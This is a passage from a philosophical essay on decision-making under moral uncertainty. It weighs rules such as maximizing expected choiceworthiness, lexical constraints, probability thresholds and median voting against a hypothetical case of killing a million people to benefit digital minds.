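Wilkinson (2022) accepts the reckless conclusion. The paper, *In defence of fanaticism*, opens with a choice between saving one life for certain and funding speculative research with a tiny chance of bringing infinitely many blissful lives into existence. Expected value theory favours the research. The argument for fanaticism uses finite payoffs and resembles the devil's exchanges. A forum *Summary* of the paper describes a series of gambles, each with 0.999999 times the previous probability of success but far more lives saved if it succeeds. If each gamble is better than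 the one before, and "better than" is transitive, the last is better than the first, however unlikely it is to save anyone.

Another argument against ceilings considers how each option affects each individual. Suppose one option gives a benefit to one of 100 people, chosen at random, and another has a 1% chance of giving all 100 a slightly larger benefit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the second option is better for each person, because it offers the same 1% chance of a larger benefit. It therefore seems better overall, although it will probably help nobody. With more people, the probability can be made arbitrarily small. This argument is harder for a defender of ceilings to dismiss than the devil's exchanges, since she can't accept it for 100 people and also hold that the hundredth beneficiary counts for much less than the first.

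Wilkinson and other defenders of fanaticism warn that people's first reactions to tiny probabilities are unreliable. Barrett, in *In Defence of Moderation*, replies that reflection strengthens the conviction that fanaticism is wrong. Tarsney (2026), in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, takes a middle position, that rationality permits a range of attitudes to extreme risks and rules out only the most sweeping forms of fanaticism and anti-fanaticism.

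Even if Barrett is right about one-in-10²¹ chances, a defender of the million people needs a ceiling low enough to matter when the probability is 1%. The case against recklessness gives no reason to set it that low.

### Harms near the limit

A low enough limit, if it can be justified, protects the million people at 1% credence, however large the gains. But the limit applies to harms as well as benefits.

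Beckstead and Thomas imagine historians in a utopia who are almost certain that the past was as good as the present but cannot rule out a conspiracy to hide its horrors. If the past was good, total value is already close to its ceiling, and a modest benefit to everyone alive adds almost nothing. It can then be better to benefit a few people if the conspiracy theory is true than to benefit everyone alive if it is false. Harming everyone alive likewise subtracts almost nothing near the ceiling, so on the welfare theory a slight benefit to a few people in the unlikely bad case could justify that harm, and only the rights theory would count against it.

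A limit on utility can also weaken the rights theory's objection. Because the utility function is curved, the starting point matters, which it doesn't under MEC. Let L be 5 × 10¹⁰, and suppose the decision-maker adds 10¹² to both options on the rights theory, for all the good things that exist whatever she does. The killings still make Seize worse by 10⁹ in choiceworthiness, but both options are now on the flat part of the curve, so their utilities differ by less than a millionth of a unit. If she still scores the welfare theory from zero, Seize wins easily at 1% credence. She can avoid this by measuring both theories from Respect, but then she needs a reason to treat that option as the baseline.

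The lower limit can make an agent reckless with lives. Suppose she is certain of the rights theory and sets L at 10⁸. Killing a million people brings her within a few billionths of the lowest possible utility. Rather than kill the million for certain, she would therefore take a gamble that has a one-in-a-million chance of killing nobody and otherwise kills all eight billion people. Beckstead and Thomas consider this kind of risk seeking especially implausible. Raising L to 5 × 10¹⁰ removes the problem when the certain option kills a million people, but not when it kills half a billion.

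## Giving constraints absolute priority

A ceiling on welfare protects the million people only if it is low, and low ceilings cause problems in other decisions. Someone could instead leave welfare unlimited and rank the constraint above it. One consideration has lexical priority over another if the second only breaks ties in the first, just as a dictionary sorts words by their second letter only when their first letters match. If the constraint against killing has lexical priority over welfare, a trillion happy lives do no more to justify Seize than one would.

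If a rights theory gives its constraint absolute priority, a decision-maker who was certain of that theory would leave the people alone however much the digital minds stood to gain. But the priority holds only if the theory is true, and the decision-maker here still has 1% credence in the welfare theory. On that theory, a killing is the loss of one life, which one equally good new life makes up for. She needs some further way to weigh the two theories.

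A decision rule can give constraints priority whichever moral theory is true. The decision-maker first removes every option that violates a constraint, or is too likely to violate one, and applies MEC to whatever remains. In the seizure case, this filter removes Seize before she adds anything up, so the size of the gain never matters. But she has no obvious reason to use such a filter when she isn't sure that constraints exist.

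### Infinite weight and Doug's lie

She could try to avoid needing a filter by giving violations of an absolute constraint infinite negative choiceworthiness. MacAskill and colleagues illustrate the consequences with a case they call Doug's Lie, in which Doug can save ten lives by telling a lie that mildly harms someone. He has 99% credence in utilitarianism and 1% in an absolutist theory on which lying is never permissible.

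| | Utilitarianism (99%) | Absolutism (1%) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie | +9.99 | −∞ | −∞ |
| Don't lie | 0 | 0 | 0 |

MEC therefore implies that Doug should let ten people die because of a theory that he thinks is almost certainly false. Reducing his credence in absolutism to one in a billion would change nothing, since any positive fraction of an infinite loss is still infinite. The constraint now swamps welfare, instead of welfare swamping the constraint. In the seizure case, an infinite weight would protect the million people at any credence above zero, but any other ban given infinite weight would also prevail at any credence above zero, however silly the ban.

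Jacob Ross suggested that Doug could either accept the conclusion or give such theories a credence that is zero or infinitely small. MacAskill and colleagues reject both responses. On the usual understanding, a credence of zero means that no evidence could change Doug's mind. But if all his intellectual peers came to accept absolutism after long reflection, he would have some reason to take it seriously. Even an infinitely small credence seems overconfident, given that Kant and Elizabeth Anscombe, on some readings, were absolutists.

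Accepting the conclusion doesn't work because MEC soon fails to rank the options. A real Doug would also have some credence in a view on which it is absolutely wrong not to save the ten, so refusing to lie would score −∞ too. He would also have some credence in views on which each option is infinitely right, so each option's expected value would combine +∞ with −∞, and that sum is undefined. The same problem arises in the seizure case if the decision-maker thinks there is any chance that Seize would lead to infinitely many happy lives.

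MacAskill and colleagues regard this too as a problem for decision theory in general, because everyone should give some credence to an infinitely good heaven open only to churchgoers. This is a fair reply to the charge that MEC has a special defect, but they also think nobody has found a wholly satisfactory solution.

Giving a constraint infinite weight fails even when no competing consideration has infinite weight. In *How to Model Lexical Priority*, Smith imagines a doctor whose patient will die without treatment. Three drugs would cure him, but their probabilities of killing him are 0.2, 0.01 and 0.00000001. The doctor should obviously choose the third, yet if a death is infinitely bad, all three have the same expected value. For the same reason, an infinite weight on killing would make it no worse to seize the resources of a million people than to seize those of one.

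### Two components instead of infinity

A lexical ranking can avoid both problems by giving each option a pair of finite numbers. The decision-maker takes the expected value of each number separately, then compares options on the first and uses the second only to break ties. If the first number represents deaths, the three drugs score −0.2, −0.01 and −0.00000001 on it, and the doctor can choose the safest.

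MacAskill and colleagues apply this to Doug. On absolutism, lying scores (−1, 10), with one violation in the top component and ten lives saved in the lower one. Utilitarianism has no such ranking, so Doug has to decide which component its numbers belong in. Utilitarian value goes in the lower component if saving a life matters equally on both theories, and in the top component if avoiding a lie matters equally on both.

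| Theory | Top component of lying | Lower component of lying |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism, matched on saving lives | 0 | 9.9 |
| Utilitarianism, matched on lying | 99 | 0 |
| Absolutism | −1 | 10 |

Refusing to lie scores zero in both components on every theory. The 99 comes from treating a lie as a tenth as bad as a death on utilitarianism. If that tenth equals one unit in the top component, ten lives are worth 100 units, and subtracting the lie leaves 99. (The original case put the cost of the lie at 0.01 rather than 0.1, which would make the figure 999.)

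Let a be Doug's credence in absolutism and q his credence in utilitarianism matched on lying. The expected top component of lying is 99q − a, which is positive when q is more than a/99. If q is exactly a/99, the top components tie, and lying is better because it saves lives. With 1% credence in absolutism, Doug should therefore lie if he has at least about 0.01% credence in utilitarianism matched on lying. MacAskill and colleagues find it more natural to match the theories on saving lives, but they aren't certain of this, and a small credence in matching them on lying is enough to make lying the better option.

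The same doubt removes the million people's protection. On an absolutist rights theory, Seize scores −10⁶ in the top component, one for each killing. The welfare theory could give a killing the same weight. Because it counts a killing as just the loss of one life, each life would then be worth one unit in the top component, and Seize would score 10¹² there. If her credence in this version were one-millionth of her credence in absolutism, the two theories' weighted scores in the top component would cancel, and any higher credence would make MEC recommend Seize. With 99% credence in absolutism and 1% in the welfare theory, she could avoid that recommendation only by putting less than about one ten-thousandth of that 1% in the version matched on killing.

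She could hardly rule that version out so firmly. Both theories take killing seriously, even though they disagree about it, and comparing them by how much a killing matters is no stranger than comparing them by how much a rescue matters. Even if she could rule it out, a larger gain from Seize would require still greater confidence. So even with lexical priority inside the rights theory, she still faces the problem of setting an exchange rate between the theories.

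MacAskill and colleagues also mention treating absolutism as a theory that only ranks options. The Borda rule would then apply, with the protection and weaknesses described earlier.

### Reasons to filter options first

A filter avoids the need for an exchange rate between killing and welfare, because the decision-maker never compares the two. She has an obvious reason to use a filter if she is certain of the rights theory, but if she is uncertain, she cannot justify it solely by saying that killing is absolutely wrong, because that is part of what she doubts.

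One possible reason to give constraints absolute priority is that respecting people is a precondition of doing good. Lee-Stronach, in *Morality, Uncertainty*, argues that absolutists can reject their critics' usual assumption that a benefit adds the same value to an act whatever else the act involves. If someone tortures a child to make a society happier, the happiness may do little or nothing to justify the act. On this view, absolutists can refuse to trade away a life without giving it infinite value, because benefits count for less when someone obtains them by wronging a person. Lee-Stronach traces the idea to Kant, who held that a good will is the condition of every other good.

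Lee-Stronach's argument makes absolute constraints easier to understand and explains why options should be filtered before their values are summed. But total utilitarians deny that the value of a happy life depends on how it came about. Someone with 1% credence in total utilitarianism therefore has 1% credence that there is no such precondition, and the argument does not show how she should handle that possibility.

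Tarsney's *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists* starts from a principle that both sides could accept, that one should not choose a stochastically dominated option. One option stochastically dominates another if, for every level of choiceworthiness, it is at least as likely to reach that level, and for some level it is more likely. Choosing a dominated option seems irrational because, whatever one hopes to achieve by it, the alternative offers at least as good a chance of doing as well.

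In Tarsney's example, someone has tickets to a big game but may be bound by a promise to help paint a friend's house. Tarsney assumes that keeping a binding promise ranks above every personal benefit and breaking one ranks below every personal cost. Helping then dominates going to the game if the promise has at least a 0.5 probability of being binding. The argument is the same whether the person has forgotten what they said or doubts that a promise made under strong painkillers counts.

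The same reasoning seems to protect the million people. If the rights theory treats leaving them alone as an absolute duty, and ranks fulfilling that duty above any gain in welfare, then Respect has a 99% chance of being at least as choiceworthy as creating a trillion happy lives, while Seize has only a 1% chance. Respect therefore dominates Seize, and would do so at any credence in the rights theory of at least 50%, however large the gain.

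However, the original case scored Respect at zero on both theories. This convention did not affect MEC's verdict, but dominance depends on where each option stands on a common scale. If Respect scores zero, only Seize has any chance of reaching 10¹², and neither option dominates. Tarsney's agent is certain that promises bind absolutely and weighs them against a ball game. The decision-maker in the seizure case would have to accept that not killing people, if the rights theory is true, is at least as choiceworthy as creating a trillion lives if the welfare theory is true, and nothing in the welfare theory commits her to that.

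Tarsney also tentatively suggests that rational choice under uncertainty may require only avoiding dominated options. Seize never dominates Respect, because Seize might be a terrible wrong and Respect is not. On this view, the decision-maker is always permitted to leave the people alone, though she may not always be required to.

A defender of the filter can fairly add that MEC isn't neutral either. It can only include a theory on which enough good could offset any wrong, and absolutists deny that this is possible. This gives the decision-maker a reason to doubt that MEC is the right rule for absolute constraints, but it doesn't show that those constraints should have a veto, particularly if she thinks they probably don't exist.

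### How likely a violation must be

A filter also needs a probability at which it applies, and Huemer (2010) considers the possibilities in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*. If any chance of a violation rules an option out, almost nothing is permissible, since whatever a person does might break a promise she has forgotten. If the violation must be certain, the filter never applies, even to Seize, because the decision-maker is only 99% sure that Seize violates a constraint.

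That leaves a threshold between zero and one. A threshold of 10% gives sensible results in both main cases. Doug may lie, and nobody may seize the resources, however large the gain in welfare, unless her credence in the absolute constraint is below 10%. This would give stronger protection than rescaling does, though someone who was 89% sure of total utilitarianism might wonder why the remaining 11% of her credence should determine what she may do.

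Any exact threshold looks arbitrary, but thresholds also have a more serious problem, which Jackson and Smith illustrate in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* with a case of two skiers. Each skier is about to cause an avalanche that will kill a different group of ten people, and a sniper can save each group only by shooting the skier who threatens it. The sniper's moral theory permits killing a deliberate attacker but absolutely forbids killing someone who threatens others by accident. She doesn't know whether either skier is acting deliberately.

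Suppose the threshold is 10% and each skier independently has an 8% chance of being innocent. The sniper may shoot either one alone. But the chance that at least one is innocent is 1 − 0.92², or about 15%, so she may not shoot both. If she treats the shots as separate choices, she may fire twice, but it seems she still may not kill both skiers with a single bullet.

Tarsney replies that the sniper makes two choices even if she carries them out with one bullet, because she could have spared either skier. This reply fails if she can only shoot both or neither. Tarsney accepts that she is then not permitted to shoot, even though she would have been permitted to kill the same two people if she had been able to aim at them separately. He calls this result extremely counterintuitive.

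Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch answer differently in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty, a reply to Jackson and Smith* (2008), applying the threshold to each person who might be wronged instead of to the total risk that someone is. Each skier faces only an 8% risk of wrongful death, so the sniper may shoot both, with any number of bullets.

Huemer objects that two separate acts can endanger the same person, which brings the original problem back. He also describes a soldier in a just war with three ways to end it, each of which would save far more lives than it would take. The soldier can shoot one man who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent civilian. He can bomb a building of 500 people, with a 10% chance that all of them are innocent. Or he can let a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million civilians. With a threshold of 10% per person,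 the soldier may not shoot the one man but may destroy the city, because each civilian had only a 10% chance of living in the city chosen.

The same issue arises in the seizure case. If the decision-maker took resources from a million people chosen by lottery from the world's eight billion, each person's risk of being killed would be one in 8,000. A rule that tolerated a 1% risk to each person would forbid taking the resources of a million known people but allow the lottery. MEC could then recommend the lottery.

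A threshold on total risk would stop the lottery, which is certain to kill someone, but not a long series of smaller risks. Suppose a hundred projects to build digital minds each have an independent 0.9% chance of killing a million people. Every project passes a 1% threshold, so MEC recommends them all if the expected gains are large enough. The chance that at least one kills a million people is about 60%.

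The decision-maker could count the projects' risks together. Huemer objects that even a court system that convicted people only when they were almost certainly guilty would, over millions of trials, punish someone innocent, so a limit on total risk would forbid nearly all punishment. If each juror counted only her own past verdicts, one who had already convicted a defendant with a 4% chance of innocence might need more certainty in her next trial than a new juror would. Huemer concludes that constraints should have large but finite weights, so that a 1% chance of a violation counts for 1% as much as a certain one. In the case of the million people, finite weights would bring back the threshold constraint that MEC overrides.

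### Absolute constraints with finite numbers

A constraint can have a finite weight and still be impossible to override. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a model of this kind, developed by Lazar and Lee-Stronach and separately by Black. In the model, the value of saving lives rises ever more slowly and never exceeds 100, while killing an innocent person scores −1,000. No number of lives saved can therefore justify an act that is certain to kill an innocent person. A 5% chance of killing one scores −50, which saving enough people can outweigh, but a chance of 10% or more scores −100 or worse, which no number of lives saved can outweigh. A more serious constraint can be given a larger negative score, which lowers the highest risk that saving lives could justify.

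For someone certain of the theory, this is an attractive way to treat constraints as absolute while still permitting everyday risks such as driving. Smith objects that it counts some people's welfare for less than others', an objection that also applies to other ceilings on welfare.

Under moral uncertainty, the effect of the cap of 100 depends on how widely it applies. If the cap is part of the rights theory, it doesn't limit welfare on the welfare theory. Suppose the first life saved is worth about one unit on both theories. Each killing then has a weight of 1,000, as in the original seizure case, and MEC again recommends Seize at 1% credence in the welfare theory. A little doubt about the absolute constraint therefore turns it, in effect, into a threshold constraint.

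If the cap applies to welfare on every theory, the people are safe. Even if Seize killed only one person, MEC would recommend it only if the decision-maker's credence in the welfare theory were above 1,000/1,100, or about 91%. But this cap limits the decision-maker's utility, so it has the usual drawbacks of such limits. For example, she would also have to refuse to kill one person for a trillion happy lives, even if she were 90% sure that total utilitarianism was true.

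Another proposal keeps the lexical ranking but ignores small risks. A strict ranking forbids driving to the pharmacy to cure a friend's headache, because avoiding even a tiny chance of a fatal crash takes priority over curing any number of headaches. In *Moral priorities under risk*, Lee-Stronach argues that outcomes with a low enough probability should not enter the calculation. Smith agrees but would keep them in the description of the choice and ignore them only when ranking options, so that new evidence can make a neglected risk count again.

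In the seizure case, the killings are certain and the constraint has 99% credence, so a reasonable cut-off would exclude neither. If the decision-maker also applied the cut-off to moral theories, she could ignore a one-in-a-million credence in the version of the welfare theory matched on killing. The top component would then contain only the killings, and Respect would win however large the gain. But the cut-off would not exclude that version if her credence in it were 0.1%. Any cut-off also faces the objection that one can divide a serious risk into parts small enough to ignore.

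### When digital minds have rights too

So far only humans could be victims, because the digital minds did not yet exist. In *Duty and Doubt*, Lazar sets out a typical deontological view on which any being with sufficiently advanced rational and moral capacities has rights, and others have duties to aid it and more demanding duties not to harm it. Lazar does not require such a being to be biological, so digital minds with those capacities would have the same rights.

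If such minds already existed and needed the million people's resources, the constraint would still forbid taking those resources, since that would kill the people, while refusing would only fail to aid the minds (whose claims to aid might count in other ways). The case is harder if both groups already depend on the same resources. Suppose a failing power grid keeps a million people and a billion digital minds alive, and its operator must disconnect one group to save the other. Disconnecting either group takes away what its members already have and need, so if killing the people violates a constraint, killing the minds does too.

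A filter that removes every option involving a violation now removes both. If the operator could also do nothing and let the whole grid fail, a strict filter would leave only that option, although everyone would die. Lee-Stronach thinks that an acceptable absolutism must prefer the less wrongful act in a forced choice, other things being equal. A lexical ranking can do this by minimizing expected violations, but the choice then depends on how many there are. Disconnecting the people would involve a million killings, and disconnecting the minds an expected billion × d, where d is the probability that the minds have rights. Under this ranking, the operator should disconnect the people if d is above 0.1%.

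This happens even with no credence in the welfare theory, and greater confidence in constraints would not prevent it. The digital minds also don't need to be super-beneficiaries, because only their number matters. Copying a program is fast, so anyone who wanted the minds to win such a conflict could make more of them before it began.

A threshold filter instead rules out an option only if the credence that it violates a constraint is high enough. With a threshold of 10%, an operator with 9% credence in digital rights may disconnect the digital minds but not the people. If her credence is 11%, the filter rules out both options, and she needs another rule to choose between them.

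Even when the filter works perfectly, it protects whoever already has the resources, which in the seizure case is the million people. If people had earlier handed over their land and power to digital minds with rights, and the minds now needed those resources to survive, taking them back would be killing, and the same constraint would forbid it.

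## Ignoring theories with very low credence

A decision-maker could remove theories, rather than filter options, before applying MEC. She chooses a threshold, t, drops every theory whose credence is below t, and applies MEC to the rest. A dropped theory has no influence on her decision, however high the stakes would be if it were true.

In the seizure case the welfare theory has a credence of 1%, so this rule protects the million people only if t is above 1%. Suppose t is 2%. The decision-maker should then leave the people alone even if the digital minds would gain a thousand times more. But if her credence in the welfare theory rises to 2.1%, its full stakes count again, and the case for Seize is 0.021 × 10¹² = 2.1 × 10¹⁰, about 21 times the case against it.

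### Whether the welfare theory is a fringe view

A threshold above 1% would be easier to defend if hardly anyone took total utilitarianism seriously. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* reports a 2020 survey of 1,785 professional philosophers. Of those who answered the question on normative ethics, about 31% accepted or leaned towards consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism, and 21% chose it alone. Deontology had 32% and virtue ethics 37%, with some respondents choosing more than one. On a question that bears more directly on constraints, whether to push a man off a bridge to save five people on the track below, 56% would not push him and 22% would.

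These shares are only a rough guide to credence. Many consequentialists reject total utilitarianism. The survey asked philosophers which view they favoured, not how confident they were, so someone who chose deontology might give consequentialism a 40% chance or a 1% chance. Only about 23% of those invited completed the survey, and philosophers may be collectively wrong. Still, if someone adopted the 21% figure as her credence in consequentialism and assigned only a twentieth of that to total utilitarianism, her credence in total utilitarianism would be about 1.1%.

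The factual assumption that digital minds can have welfare is not a fringe view either. In the PhilPapers survey, 39% of respondents accepted or leaned towards the view that some future AI systems are conscious, and 27% rejected or leaned against it.

### What a low threshold removes

The rule is more useful against theories with far lower credence, such as heavily amplified ones. If the decision-maker halves her credence each time the stakes double, the total case for Seize is infinite without the rule, as in the earlier example. Suppose she starts with half of her 1% on the original welfare theory. Each version then adds 5 × 10⁹ to the case for Seize. If t is one in a million, the rule leaves only the first 13 versions, which add up to 6.5 × 10¹⁰. If she spreads her 99% credence in the rights theory in the same way, 19 versions remain, and the case against Seize is about 9.4 × 10⁹. Both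 sums are now finite, so MEC can compare them, but it still recommends Seize.

She can ignore remote factual possibilities too. *Tiny probabilities of great value* compares a charity that saves one life for certain with another that has a 10⁻²⁶ chance of saving 10²⁷ lives. The second saves ten lives in expectation, but someone who ignores such small chances should choose the first.

If she ignores both improbable theories and improbable facts, she has to decide whether to assess them separately or together. Suppose she has 1% credence in the welfare theory and 10% credence that the digital minds would have any welfare, so the probability that both are true is 0.1%. If t is 0.5% and she assesses the combination as a whole, she ignores it and the people are safe. If she assesses the theory and the fact separately, both exceed the threshold, and MEC narrowly recommends Seize.

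### Counting theories

A threshold also makes the result depend on how finely she divides theories. Total utilitarians disagree about whether welfare consists of pleasure, satisfied desires or a longer list of goods. Suppose she has 10% credence in total utilitarianism, split equally among 20 versions, so that each has 0.5%. With t at 2%, the rule drops all 20, even if they all favour Seize.

The same thing can happen to the rights theory. Suppose she has 5% credence in total utilitarianism, which she counts as one theory, and divides the other 95% equally among 100 versions of the rights theory. They differ only in how much a killing weighs, which is as much as 1,000 lives not saved in the first version, 1,001 in the second, and so on. Each version gets 0.95%, so the rule drops them all and leaves only total utilitarianism. She should then kill the million people for a net gain of one life,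 although she is 95% sure that this would be mass murder. Plain MEC would require a net gain of about 19 billion lives.

Such divisions arise naturally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a person may have some credence in a vast number of theories, such as versions of prioritarianism that give slightly different weights to the worse off. She could group the theories that agree about the case, but this would bring back the amplified ones. The most extreme version of the welfare theory would then belong to a group with 1% credence, and any threshold that kept the group would also keep that version.

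Tail discounting avoids the problem by ignoring a fixed amount of probability, whichever theories it belongs to. For each option, the decision-maker ranks the possible results from worst to best and ignores a probability of t at each end. Seize has a 99% chance of scoring −10⁹ and a 1% chance of scoring 10¹². With t at 0.5%, she ignores half of the 1% chance of the gain and an equal probability of the loss. The remainder is (0.005 × 10¹²) − (0.985 × 10⁹), or about 4 × 10⁹, so she should still choose Seize. She should choose Respect once t reaches about 0.9%, and at 1% she should choose it however large the gain. These figures are the same whether the 1% belongs to one welfare theory or is spread over a hundred that agree about the gain.

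### Reasons for neglecting small probabilities

The idea of ignoring very small probabilities is much older than the literature on moral uncertainty. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* traces it to Nicolaus Bernoulli, who proposed it in 1714 as a solution to the St. Petersburg paradox. In that game, someone flips a coin until it lands heads, and the prize is 2ⁿ dollars, where n is the number of flips. Each possible number of flips adds one dollar to the expected prize, so the expected prize is infinite, yet few people would pay much to play. If a player ignores every result with a probability below one in a million, the game is worth only 19 dollars.

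Bradley Monton defends this approach in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*. He argues that in some situations, people who maximize expected utility will very probably end up needlessly poor and close to death. He concludes that they should treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever the payoffs. Nicholas J. J. Smith, another defender, asks in *Is Evaluative Compositionality a Requirement of Rationality?* (2014) whether the values and probabilities of a gamble's possible outcomes must determine how a rational person values it. If not, a rational person might be able to ignore the least likely outcomes.

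*Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen 2022) weakens a common argument for maximizing expected utility, that doing so almost certainly gives the best results in the long run. In its example, Satan offers Pascal a coin toss every fifty years. Heads will bring bliss to an immense number of planets, and tails will bring everyone on Earth fifty years of torment. The coin is so biased that it will almost certainly never land heads, but the prize is so large that Pascal, who maximizes expected utility, accepts every time. He almost certainly gets worse results in the long run than if he had always refused.

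The long-run argument is even weaker for moral theories. Someone who enters a thousand lotteries with a 1% chance of winning each will probably win about ten times, but if the welfare theory is false, it is false every time she acts on it. But the same is true of a theory with 40% credence, so this gives no reason to ignore only improbable theories.

Rethink Priorities' *an epistemic defense of rounding down* holds that we sometimes have good reasons to round very low probabilities down to zero. One reason might be that nobody can reliably distinguish a probability of 10⁻²⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁵, although the difference changes an expected value by a factor of 100,000. This reason is less persuasive for a credence of 1%. The decision-maker may well be unsure whether her credence in the welfare theory is 1% or 0.1%, and that uncertainty is enough to put MEC's verdict in doubt. But it gives her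 a reason to examine her credence more carefully rather than round it down to zero.

### Objections to neglecting them

Critics say any particular threshold is arbitrary. The objection is serious when a change in credence from 1.9% to 2.1% determines whether a million people live.

Yoaav Isaacs has argued that the simplest versions of the idea can also violate dominance. Suppose one option will certainly save one person. Another is a lottery with 1,000 equally likely results, which save 1,001 people, 1,002 people and so on up to 2,000. Someone who ignores every result with a probability below 1% ignores all 1,000 of them, so by her rule she should save the one person, even though the lottery is certain to save more than a thousand. Baker also mentions Isaacs's objection that discounting treats a lottery with a tiny chance of doom and a near-certainty of winning a penny as if the penny were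 guaranteed.

A defender of discounting needs a way to ignore the mugger's promise without ignoring every result of a lottery like the one with 1,000 results. Pietro Cibinel argues that this leads to a dilemma. As Baker summarizes it, discounting either fails to avoid fanaticism or produces circular preferences.

Kosonen's main concern is that someone who discounts small probabilities can make a series of choices that leaves her certainly worse off. The same can happen to someone who ignores moral theories in which she has low credence. Suppose the threshold t is 1% and the decision-maker has 0.9% credence in the welfare theory. She is about to hear a debate that is equally likely to raise this to 1.2% or lower it to 0.6%. For now she ignores the welfare theory and regards Seize as a terrible wrong, so she pays a small sum for a contract that forbids her to choose it. If her credence rises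 to 1.2%, MEC recommends Seize, and she pays again to cancel the contract. If it falls, she would have left the people alone anyway. In both cases she would have acted the same way without the contract and kept her money.

Kosonen examines several ways to avoid such losses, including sticking resolutely to a plan, but still regards the losses as a difficult challenge for anyone who discounts small probabilities. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, tail discounting is vulnerable too.

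Small probabilities can also add up, as with the hundred projects that each had a 0.9% chance of killing a million people. Someone who considered each project separately and ignored chances below 1% would ignore the danger altogether.

### Excluding what one knows to be false

Knowledge-first decision theory gives a less arbitrary reason to ignore a possibility. On this view, a person may ignore any possibility she knows is false, even if her credence in it is above zero. She presumably knows that the mugger has no secret powers, so she should keep her wallet. If she knew that total utilitarianism was false, she could ignore it too, despite her 1% credence in it.

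Baker denies that we have this kind of knowledge about every theory with high stakes. For all we know, total utilitarianism or some form of absolutism is true. Baker also gives two arguments that we cannot rule out every amplified theory. One is that a theory and its amplified version agree about every case, offer the same explanations, and are about equally simple and general. We could tell them apart only by raw intuition, which is too weak to show that every version with extreme stakes is false.

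The other argument relies on the idea that someone who knows something could not easily have been wrong. If a person glances into a hall that contains exactly 50 people and judges that it holds at least 50, she does not know this, because she might easily have judged the same if there had been 49. Suppose that a theory counts as fanatical once its stakes are k times the original. Someone who rejects the version with a factor of exactly k because it is fanatical could easily have rejected a version with a factor slightly below k for the same reason. She would then have been mistaken, since that version is not fanatical. So she does not know that the version with a factor of k is false.

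The argument about the hall works only near the boundary. Someone who sees five hundred people in a hall can know that there are at least fifty, and in the same way she might know that a version with a factor of a trillion times k is false. Baker needs only some fanatical versions to survive, but this argument protects only the mildest ones, while the argument from intuition is not limited to versions near the boundary.

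The seizure case needs neither argument about amplification, because the original welfare theory already favours Seize. A defender of the million people could instead claim to know that killing them would be wrong and infer that any theory requiring it is false. Many people would feel entitled to say this, and if they are right, knowledge-first decision theory rules out killing the million for a gain of any size. But it is hard to claim this knowledge while seriously doubting whether constraints exist, and philosophers' support for consequentialism gives her some reason for that doubt. If she only thinks she knows, knowledge-first decision theory does not permit her to exclude any theory.

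### Trimmed means and medians

Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, treat theories as voters whose votes are weighted by credence. They call a decision rule k-fanatical if, for any set of theories and options, adding some theories with a total credence of at most k can change the rule's ranking to the one it would give if only the added theories counted. Since k can be anything below one half, the definition covers swamping as well as domination by tiny credences. They prove that MEC is k-fanatical for every such k, however small.

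Their main example is a firefighting robot that has time to attend to only one of two rooms. In the right-hand room, the robot can see a collapsed person, who will die without help. The left-hand room is closed, and there is a 50% chance that its four residents are at home. The robot has 99% credence in utilitarianism, which favours the left-hand room because going there would save two lives in expectation. It has 1% credence in a deontological theory with a very strong duty to save a person in immediate danger.

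| | Utilitarianism (99%) | Deontology (1%) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left room | −1 | −10,000 | −100.99 |
| Right room | −2 | −1,000 | −11.98 |

MEC sends the robot right because of a theory the robot considers almost certainly false. Szabo and colleagues propose two alternatives that both send it left. One, the trimmed mean, removes the theories that give an option its lowest and highest scores, up to a total credence of k at each end, and averages the rest. With k at 10%, this removes deontology and leaves scores of about −1 and −2. They prove that theories can dominate this rule, by their definition, if and only if their total credence exceeds k.

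The weighted median rule goes further, because it is not k-fanatical for any k below one half. An option's weighted median is the score for which at most half of the credence is in theories that score the option higher, and at most half is in theories that score it lower. In the robot's case, the medians are again −1 and −2.

In the seizure case, the median score of Seize is −10⁹ and that of Respect is zero, so Respect wins however much the digital minds gain. Dividing the rights theory into a hundred similar versions makes no difference. Adding Replace, the third option that defeated the rescaling rules, also makes no difference, because the median is calculated separately for each option. But the rule ignores every other theory once one theory has more than half of the credence. Szabo and colleagues acknowledge that this may be a serious drawback, and suggest that moderate trimming is probably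 a better compromise.

Medians also depend on where each theory sets its zero point. Suppose the decision-maker has 40% credence in the welfare theory and 30% in each of two rights theories. Respect scores zero on all three. Seize scores 10¹² on the welfare theory and −10⁹ on each rights theory, so its median is −10⁹ and Respect wins. Now add 10¹⁰ to both options on one of the rights theories, for good things that exist whatever she does. Seize still scores 10⁹ less than Respect on that theory, but the median of Seize is now 9 × 10⁹, while that of Respect is still zero. By the median, she should now choose Seize, even though theories with 60% of her credence favour Respect. Szabo and colleagues assume that all theories share a zero point.

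### The protection at different credences

The table shows roughly how much credence the decision-maker must have in the welfare theory for each rule to recommend Seize. These thresholds apply when she divides her credence between the two original theories and Respect scores zero on both.

| Rule | Net gain of one life per victim | Net gain of a million | Net gain of a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
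| MEC | 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| Credence threshold of 2% | 98% | 2% | 2% |
| Tail discounting, 2% at each end | 98% | 2.1% | 2% |
| Trimmed mean, 10% at each end | 90% | 10% | 10% |
| Median | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Ignoring more credence better protects the million people from being killed for enormous gains. But if the rule ignores enough credence, it ignores the rights theory too, and the people are then less protected from being killed for small gains. With 10% trimmed at each end, a decision-maker who has 9% credence in the rights theory should kill them for a net gain of one life per victim. Under MEC, she should kill them only for a net gain of at least about 99 lives per victim.

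## Following one theory or bargaining between them

Under the median rule, the decision-maker follows a single theory whenever she gives it more than half of her credence. Under My Favourite Theory, she follows whichever theory she finds most probable, even if her credence in it is far below one half. Edward Gracely defended this view in 1996, as did Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman in 2014. Because the rule never adds up stakes, it rules out swamping and needs no exchange rate between theories.

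With only two theories, as in the seizure case, its verdicts match those of the median rule. Under both, she should leave the million people alone if she gives the rights theory more than half of her credence, however much the digital minds would gain.

### How many theories there are

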